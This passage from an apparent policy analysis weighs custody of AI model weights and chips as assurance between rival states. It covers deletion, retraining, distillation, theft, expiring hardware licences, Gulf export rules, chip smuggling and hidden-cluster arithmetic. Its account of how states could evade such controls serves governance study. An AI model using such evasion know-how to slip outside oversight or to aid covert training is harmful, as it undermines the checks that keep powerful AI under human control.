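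| Jointly keyed training | One of the keys | Not while the outsider keeps its key | The hardware is secure and the developer does not retrain the model elsewhere |

### Proving that no copy is left

A model already in use can go into exclusive custody only if the developer deletes every other copy. Mathematical proofs are of limited help in verifying this. For example, *ZK-APEX* (2025) presents a method for making a model forget particular data. The person holding the model can prove that they altered it as required without revealing the weights, but the proof does not rule out that they kept a copy of the old model. Secure deletion is a separate problem and often requires trusted hardware.

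Harack and colleagues point out that a computer's memory can be verifiably wiped. Inspectors could therefore confirm that a particular machine no longer held the weights, but they could not rule out a copy on a machine they had never seen. Inspectors trying to account for Iran's uranium at least have a starting figure, whereas an outsider would have to rely on the developer's own records of how many copies of the weights it had made. A small error also matters far more with weights, because a developer that deletes 999 of 1,000 copies still has the whole model, while Iran would keep only a tenth of its uranium if it handed over 90 percent.

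Even an honest developer might fail. Suppose it has 200 copies on servers, backups and staff computers, and a 99 percent chance of finding and deleting each one. The chance that it deletes them all is

0.99²⁰⁰ = 0.13

or 13 percent. More likely than not, a copy would survive by accident, and a rival that discovered it could not easily tell the accident from a violation.

Staff might report a hidden copy of the weights. Baker and colleagues note that large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of employees, and they recommend protecting those who report violations. Reporting should work better against secret use than secret storage, because a developer needs engineers and many chips to run a large model at scale, while one loyal employee can keep a drive in a safe.

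### Retraining and distillation

Suppose the custodian really does have the only copy. The developer still has its training data, its code, its staff and probably its chips. This is a large residual capacity, and a simple formula shows how long the developer would need to replace the model. If the original training run took W chip-days, the developer now has N chips, and its methods have become g times as efficient, retraining takes

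W / (N × g) days

A developer that trained a model on 10,000 chips for 100 days could repeat the run in 25 days if it later had 20,000 chips and methods that were twice as efficient. It could also skip the failed experiments that preceded the original run. Baker and colleagues expect chips and methods to keep improving, so the time a rival gains from custody would shrink every year. Custody of weights would therefore need a limit on the developer's chips, much as the 2015 deal limited Iran's centrifuges.

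Retraining a leading model is expensive, which should discourage some developers from doing it. Patell and Guest (2026) make this point in *Demonstrating Restraint* about a related scheme, in which AI systems would lock themselves if their owner attacked another country. The owner could train new systems without the lock, but only at a cost. That cost may do little to deter a government that believes its security depends on the model. Scher and Thiergart think negotiators must plan for states that would spend more than a model's original training cost to get around an agreement, if they could do it secretly.

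The deposit also becomes less valuable as a hostage when developers train better models. Uranium enriched to 60 percent will be as useful for a bomb in ten years as it is today, but a developer may hardly want a model back after two or three years. To keep the rival reassured, the developer would have to deposit each new model when it finished training.

A developer could get round custody without repeating the original training by distilling the model, which means collecting its answers to many questions and training another model to imitate them. The imitation might be worse than the original but could still be good enough for the purpose the rival fears. The developer could save the answers before it deposited the weights, or collect them afterwards if it were still allowed to use the model. Harack and colleagues list copying through queries among the things that encryption cannot prevent.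 A custodian could limit the number of queries, but a developer that sells access to its model legitimately produces vast numbers of answers, and custody becomes less exclusive as that use grows.

### Theft from the custodian

A custodian gives thieves another target. Harack and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody believed any civilian AI data centre could withstand a serious attack by a state with strong cyber capabilities. The hardware security features that confidential computing relies on have a mixed record. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who broke a certified Intel security module with a laptop in 2020, and 55 vulnerabilities disclosed in Intel and AMD security features in 2024. Manufacturers often cannot repair a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

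The next inventory will reveal a theft of uranium, but copying model weights leaves the original file unchanged. The custodian may therefore never notice the theft, and the developer may learn of it only when someone else starts using its model.

Scher and Thiergart describe a proposal by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt to limit how fast data can leave a data centre, so that stealing a model would take too long. A one-terabyte file takes about 2 hours and 13 minutes to send at one gigabit per second, but about 93 days at one megabit per second. A testing centre that only has to report a pass or a fail could use an even slower connection. Guards would still have to search everyone leaving the building for copies of the model.

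Harack and colleagues expect that each side might want the right to wipe or destroy a neutral data centre's memory if someone attacks the centre. That is reasonable when the developer has another copy of the model. But if the data centre holds the only copy, the other side could permanently destroy the model by claiming to have detected an attack.

### What the custodian stands to gain

Russia was a fairly safe custodian for Iran's uranium because it already had plenty of its own. But almost any government would gain from a leading AI model, and one that lacked the chips to run it could sell a copy to someone who had them. A custodian of weights could also return the file on the agreed day and secretly keep a copy, so even a perfectly drafted return clause would not protect the developer. Russia or Turkey, by contrast, could have kept Iran's uranium only by openly refusing to return it.

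If being the only owner of a model is worth $10 billion, and there is a 5 percent chance that the custodian will copy it, depositing the model costs the developer $500 million on average. The developer would want at least that much in return. Most leading models belong to companies, so a government that promised to deposit one would have to pay or compel the owner.

Williamson's advice to choose a holder with little use for the hostage is hard to follow for model weights. The best candidate would be a country that already has an equally good model, but that country is likely to be the rival. Harack and colleagues prefer a neutral state, or several, so that no single host can win concessions by threatening to shut down its data centre. They argue that hosting gives a state little power beyond what it might learn from the information inside. That exception is serious when the data centre holds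 the weights of a leading model.

Encryption protects the developer better than the choice of host does. If one country stored the encrypted weights and others held the keys, the host could not use the weights. This makes weights easier to entrust to a custodian than Iran's uranium, which Russia could have used at any time. The protection weakens whenever someone tests or runs the model, because the hardware must then decrypt the weights.

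Patell and Guest consider what the United States could deposit to reassure its rivals if it gained a decisive lead in AI. They see three difficulties. It is unclear when the United States should get the deposit back. A deposit large enough to matter today might be trivial to a country made rich by AI. And a country with such a lead might take the deposit back by force. They suggest that the holder could destroy the deposit as soon as an attack began. Destroying model weights at that point would be too late, because the United States could have secretly copied the file beforehand. Patell and Guest think AI chips are a more promising deposit, because the owner can keep using them remotely while the holder can seize or destroy them.

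### How long a lock can last

Escrow of weights looks most practical for holding back a new model for a few weeks while both sides test it, which is the use Harack and colleagues had in mind. If the developer trained the model under joint keys, there are no old copies to find. When the developer gets the model depends on the test result. The 2015 escrow for Iran's unfinished fuel plates worked similarly.

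Such a lock works only for as long as the developer would need to retrain the model. If the tests take 30 days and retraining takes 100, the developer will get its model sooner by waiting. Once better chips and methods have cut retraining to 25 days, the developer could train a second copy before the tests ended. The rival could then rely on the lock only if it also knew how the developer was using its other chips.

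## Proposals to place AI chips under outside control

Many proposals start with chips, because how soon a developer could retrain a locked model depends on the chips it has. Nobody can copy a chip, and inspectors can count chips, record their serial numbers and track them between buildings. A developer needs thousands of chips to train a leading model, and that many are easy to notice. In 2025 an Nvidia H100, the usual unit for comparing AI chips, cost about $31,000 and drew 700 watts, so 100,000 of them would cost about $3.1 billion and draw 70 megawatts, not counting cooling.

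Few companies make AI chips. Nvidia designs the vast majority, TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors inside them, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. These figures come from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group. Scher and his colleagues add that China has its own emerging supply chain.

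### Why owners will not leave chips in a warehouse

Iran's uranium costs little to store and will still be usable in a century, whereas AI chips are typically useful for only a few years and their owners need them every day. If 100,000 H100s last four years, they lose about $2.1 million in value each day, whether or not anyone uses them. A company that locked them up during 60 days of talks at a government's request would give up $128 million.

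Most proposals therefore let owners keep using their chips while somebody else controls where the chips are or what they do. Owners give up much less this way, but the custodian's job is harder. Russia only had to keep Iran's uranium out of Iran, whereas a custodian of working chips has to distinguish permitted work, such as running an existing model, from forbidden training.

The short life of chips helps a rival in one way, because the owner of hidden chips has to replace them as they wear out. If inspectors began watching the factories, within several years they would have seen most of the world's working chips being made.

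### Gathering chips into monitored data centres

Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at all mental tasks. The draft measures training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. The coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a limit that some models of 2025 had already passed, and American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve any run above 10²². To enforce these limits, the coalition would control chips as follows:

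1. Within 120 days, each country finds every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s and places it in a declared data centre.
2. Each country gives the coalition's technical body a register of these chips and updates it at least every 90 days.
3. Owners give 14 days' notice before moving chips and wait for approval. Broken chips count as working ones until inspectors have certified their destruction.
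4. Inspectors check what the chips are doing, using cameras, power measurements and repeat runs of declared work. If they still cannot tell, the owner must switch the chips off.
5. Inspectors track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and the coalition may cap yearly production.

Private owners would keep their chips. Large data centres would stay where they are, but owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a bigger building and use them over a network, as cloud customers already do. Scher and his colleagues chose the limit of 16 because, on optimistic assumptions, 16 H100s need about a week to complete 10²² operations and two years to complete 10²⁴. Few individuals own that many. The researchers also considered starting with the largest data centres and working down. This would suit inspectors better but give governments more time to hide the smaller ones.

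Since the chips stay in their owner's country, this is a form of sealing in place, and a rival would have very little time to react if the owner took back control of them. On the same assumptions, 100,000 H100s would pass the limit of 10²⁴ operations in under three hours and finish a run a hundred times larger in 12 days. North Korea needed seven or eight weeks to turn its sealed fuel rods into one bomb's worth of plutonium.

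Scher and his colleagues acknowledge the problem. They estimate that a country might need a decade or more to build AI infrastructure if governments had dismantled both the chips and the factories. They chose to leave the chips in use so that people could keep the benefits of existing AI, and they rely on other governments to intervene quickly. The draft also allows for chips that the coalition's Executive Council could disable remotely. But the council would at first consist only of the United States and China, and both would have to agree to any new action. Read literally, this would let either country veto an order to disable its own chips, just as Russia could have vetoed measures against Syria. The other country would then have to use sanctions or force.

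Another limitation of the draft is that its restrictions apply mainly to training, because it assumes that existing models are safe to run. If a model could already do much of the work of AI research, the owner could use permitted computing time to find better training methods. Scher and his colleagues accept that governments would then have to control how models are run too, which would be more intrusive.

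### Hosting the chips in a third country

If governments are worried about withdrawal, the MIRI draft suggests moving important AI infrastructure to third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if the owner left the agreement. The owner could still use the chips over a network, which is partly why Patell and Guest preferred chips to model weights as a deposit.

A country that lost its chips abroad would need new chips and somewhere to put them. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) estimates that connecting a 100-megawatt data centre takes about two years in the United States. If the country had no spare data centres at home, its rival would gain up to two years, which is far better than three hours. The rival would have to make sure that the country had no suitable empty buildings.

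The host has much more to gain from seizing chips than Kazakhstan would have from keeping Iran's uranium. It could use them at once, or threaten to seize them unless the owner paid more. Williamson's advice about choosing a hostage is as hard to follow for chips as for weights. The owner could encrypt its data and deny the host spare parts, but the chips might still be valuable for several years. A lock that stopped the chips from working without the owner's permission would be better protection. The host could still destroy the chips, but it could not profit from stealing them.

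A neighbour that is not party to the agreement can also destroy chips deposited in a neutral country. During the 2026 war, Iran attacked data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates with drones and missiles. Just Security reported in August that Amazon's servers in both countries had been offline since early March.

### Chips that run only with several parties' permission

Hardware locks could replace some of this reliance on a host. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding to AI chips a device that checks whether they are following agreed rules. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned the work. The device's main parts are a "guarantee processor" that monitors what the chip does and a secure enclosure that protects the hardware from tampering. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*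 (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers building these parts into new chips and fitting them to existing ones.

Governments would still have to agree on which chips need the device. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) distinguishes between requiring it on every chip above a certain performance level and requiring it only for certain users or uses. Negotiators would also have to decide whether to exempt consumer graphics chips, and whether to inspect or ban groups of chips that lack the device.

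The simplest rule for such a lock is a licence that expires. The MIRI draft describes a version in which every new AI chip needs regular approval from several parties and stops working without it. If a country withdrew from the agreement, the others could disable its chips by not renewing their approval. This gives a rival far more control than a seal does, because the owner has the chips but cannot use them for long without the rival's consent.

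How much control licences provide depends on how long each one lasts. If the lock controls only whether the chips run, a country with 100,000 H100s that breaks the agreement just after renewing its licences can keep using the chips until those licences expire.

| Licence period | Operations the country can still complete |
|---|---|
| 30 days | 2.6 × 10²⁶ |
| 1 day | 8.6 × 10²⁴ |
| 1 hour | 3.6 × 10²³ |

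Only the hourly licence would keep the country below the draft's limit of 10²⁴. But with hourly licences, a brief network fault could stop every AI service in the country, and any party whose approval was required could demand concessions in return for it. Requiring three approvals out of five, for example, would reduce both dangers, as it does when several holders share the key to a model's weights. A guarantee processor that could recognise forbidden training would be better still, because licences could then safely last longer.

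No such lock is ready to withstand a determined state. The MIRI draft cites a 2024 estimate that it would take two to five years to develop one that could resist a capable government acting in secret, and notes little progress in the following year. Less secure versions might take only months. Until then, a government that physically held its chips could take its time trying to break the locks, or refuse to install updates. Inspectors would still need to know where the chips were.

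### Chips as a reward for restraint

Other proposals would offer chips to countries in return for accepting limits on AI. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024) is modeled on President Dwight Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, which combined promises to spread the benefits of nuclear technology with measures to limit its dangers. It proposes that the United States and its democratic allies regulate their own most advanced AI, share its benefits with other countries and prevent outsiders from undercutting them.

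*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a stricter exchange, called a Secure Chips Agreement, under which states could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their regulation of frontier AI. The MIRI draft also restricts chip sales to non-members, so that states get chips by joining.

Chip suppliers have more bargaining power than the founders of the IAEA's fuel bank, who had to let customers keep their right to enrich uranium. Reactor operators could buy fuel elsewhere, but the best AI chips have very few sellers. This advantage will shrink if China's chip industry catches up.

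A more awkward problem is that chips given as a reward can be used for what the supplier fears. A country has to enrich reactor fuel further before it can make a bomb, but it can start training a model as soon as the chips arrive. Renting out chips in a data centre abroad would be safer, because the supplier could cut off access if the customer broke its promise. But a country that worries about being cut off would prefer to own the chips.

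### American conditions on chips in the Gulf

American rules for chips in Gulf data centres are the closest governments have come to custody of chips, though Washington's aim was only to sell chips to the region without letting China use them. When the Biden administration allowed Microsoft to supply advanced AI technology to the UAE in 2024, it required G42, an Emirati state-backed AI company, to cut its ties with Chinese technology firms and engineers, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. In May 2025 the American and Emirati presidents attended the unveiling of a planned five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 would lead a consortium with American partners.

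That November the Commerce Department approved the export of 35,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell processors to G42 and to Humain, a Saudi company, with "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Just Security reports that American export licences also limited China's remote access to data centres in the UAE. The United States thus kept some control over who used the chips after export, which is much of what a custodian would want. But its control was legal rather than physical. If a buyer broke the terms, Washington could block further sales, but it did not hold the chips already delivered.

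The conditions on G42's chips lasted about eight months. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), a rule that took effect on 10 July, lets the Emirati government and approved companies obtain advanced AI chips without licences. The approved companies include G42, its affiliate Core42, Amazon, Apple and xAI (Freifeld, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, 2026). Other Emirati buyers still need licences, and general restrictions on dangerous uses and users remain. G42 and Core42 must become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply for approval again.

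The Commerce Department defends the change by pointing to the UAE's own export controls and to an American control officer stationed there. These are reasonable safeguards against resale of the chips to China, but they do less to stop a Chinese developer from using the chips over the internet, because no hardware crosses a border. Just Security points out that the limits on remote access ended with the licences, and that the UAE appears to have made no new security commitments in return. If G42 becomes American-owned, the US government will regain some oversight, though the buildings will still be in the UAE.

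| Arrangement | Who owns the chips | Who operates them | Who can stop them |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42's chips in the UAE | G42 | G42 and its partners | The operator or the Emirati government |
| American companies' chips in the UAE | The companies | The companies or local partners | The operator or the Emirati government |
| MIRI draft | Present owners | Present owners, under inspection | The owner, or the United States and China together if the chips have remote switches |
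| Deposit in a third country | The depositor | The depositor, over a network | The depositor or the host |
| Expiring licences | Present owners | Present owners | The owner, or enough licensors to block renewal |

The rule gives the American government no way to switch off chips in the UAE. The government's main leverage is over future supply, because a buyer that lost access to new chips would fall behind within a few years. The government could also restore the licence requirement.

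The United States dropped the earlier conditions while rewarding the UAE for its help in the war with Iran, which had nothing to do with how safely G42 kept its chips. The conditions gave no lasting assurance because they were as easy to cancel as the bet made by Schelling's house buyer. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* recommends replacing such one-off deals with a common framework and formal oversight, which would make it harder, but not impossible, for a government to trade the conditions away.

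### Smuggled chips and the declaration problem

A register of chips is useful only if it is nearly complete, and recent smuggling cases suggest that would be difficult. Fortune reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence that anyone was diverting the company's chips to China, and that its hardware was too large to smuggle easily. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three men connected with Super Micro Computer, an Nvidia customer, with smuggling. One was a co-founder of Super Micro, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO’s smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026).

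On 3 December 2026 Huang changed his position in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he said, as quoted in NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). According to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026), he explained that the supply chain is very complicated because Nvidia sells chips to other companies that build the computers. Nvidia's records therefore begin with the first buyer and may contain little information about where a chip ended up.

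Huang also described Nvidia's difficulties with Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore. He learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating whether Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. Nvidia later discovered that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips at Megaspeed's data centres, and it stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Whether or not any chips were diverted, Nvidia, the world's largest chip designer, could not readily check on its own products at a customer's site.

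People can use chips remotely without being identified, even when the chips' location is known. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Senator Tim Scott, the committee's chairman, citing reports of Chinese developers using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Inspectors would need to know who was using each data centre as well as how many chips were in it.

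*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates how many chips might be missing from a worldwide register. The companies that own 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips produced can be identified. Investigators could probably trace much of the other 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Most of those are probably in ordinary businesses and universities rather than a secret project. But inspectors checking a declaration would face the same difficulty as in Syria, because a 1 percent error in the production figure would be 202,000 chips.

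Smuggling also gives governments a reason to declare too little. A state that listed smuggled chips would be admitting that its companies had broken another country's law, and it might not know about all the chips. Negotiators could offer an amnesty for chips declared before a deadline. The MIRI draft suggests a similar incentive for private owners, in which governments would buy their chips or subsidise electricity for those who bring them in. Syria had no comparable incentive to correct its chemical weapons declaration after 2014. The MIRI draft also proposes using sales records, satellite images, electricity data and whistleblowers to look for the remaining chips.

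### How many hidden chips would undo a deposit?

Suppose a country places a million H100s under outside control, and its rival fears a training run of 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the MIRI draft's limit. If W is the number of operations in the run, r the number each chip completes in a day and t the number of days available, the country needs

N = W / (r × t)

hidden chips. On the draft's assumptions, r is about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ for an H100. Completing the run in a year would therefore take 3,200 chips, or 0.32 percent of the deposit. Iran would have to hold back about 11 percent of its 60 percent enriched uranium to keep enough for one weapon.

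The number of hidden chips needed does not depend on the size of the deposit. If the country handed over two million chips instead of one million, 3,200 hidden ones would still be enough. The deposit does delay the run, because the hidden chips would take a year to finish what the million could have finished in 28 hours. Whether a year is long enough depends on how likely the rival is to find the hidden chips.

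Those chances are uncertain. The 3,200 chips would cost about $100 million and draw 2.2 megawatts, well within a government's means. Scher and his colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with about 10,000 H100s, but are unsure about 1,000. *How to Catch a GPU* is more cautious. It says nobody could fully rule out a deliberately hidden facility even with 10,000 or 100,000 chips, though 100,000 would be difficult to hide. A government might also spread its 3,200 chips over 200 sites of 16 each, the largest group that escapes monitoring. The draft forbids linking such sites for training, and slow connections between them would make training less efficient, but inspectors would have far more places to search.

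Better training methods make the problem worse each year. The MIRI draft cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three annually. If that continued, a country could match the model its rival feared with steadily fewer chips:

| Years after the deposit | Hidden H100s needed to train the model in a year | Share of the million-chip deposit |
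|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,200 | 0.32% |
| 1 | 1,070 | 0.11% |
| 2 | 360 | 0.04% |
| 3 | 120 | 0.01% |
| 4 | 40 | 0.004% |
| 5 | 13 | 0.001% |

By the fifth year, the country could do it with fewer chips than the draft lets anyone own without monitoring. These figures somewhat understate the chips needed, since a secret project would also have to run experiments. If the experiments took four times as much computation as the final run, the country would need 16,000 chips at the start, or 1.6 percent of its deposit. But that would delay the decline in chips needed by only a year and a half.

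An agency could respond by lowering its limits as methods improve, as *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes, but before long it would be trying to monitor ordinary computers. The MIRI draft would instead restrict research on better methods. This would go well beyond custody, because inspectors would have to find out what researchers were working on. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways of checking such restrictions, some of them aimed at secret projects. None could remove the knowledge a country's researchers already had, just as custody of Iran's uranium could not remove its engineers' knowledge of centrifuges.

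### Could rivals agree on a custodian?

The United States and China would struggle to find a neutral host for their chips. The UAE has money, energy and experience building data centres, but Washington now treats it much like a long-standing ally, and American officials have worried for years about its ties to China. Each side could reasonably suspect that the other had more influence there. Locks built into the chips raise a similar problem, because China would have to trust hardware designed by an American company. Both governments would need to inspect the design and watch the factory.

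The MIRI draft mentions an arrangement that needs no neutral party, in which American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's data centres so that either country could permanently shut down the other's chips. This resembles the matched deposits in Nepal, because a country that broke the agreement would expect to lose its chips.

Striking first would bring less advantage than it might with stored warheads, because a country whose data centres had been shut down could still shut down the other's if its switch did not depend on the chips it had lost. But a country with a few thousand hidden chips might gain from a general shutdown, since it would then have one of the few large clusters still running. Each side could therefore accept the switches only if it had some confidence in the other's declaration.
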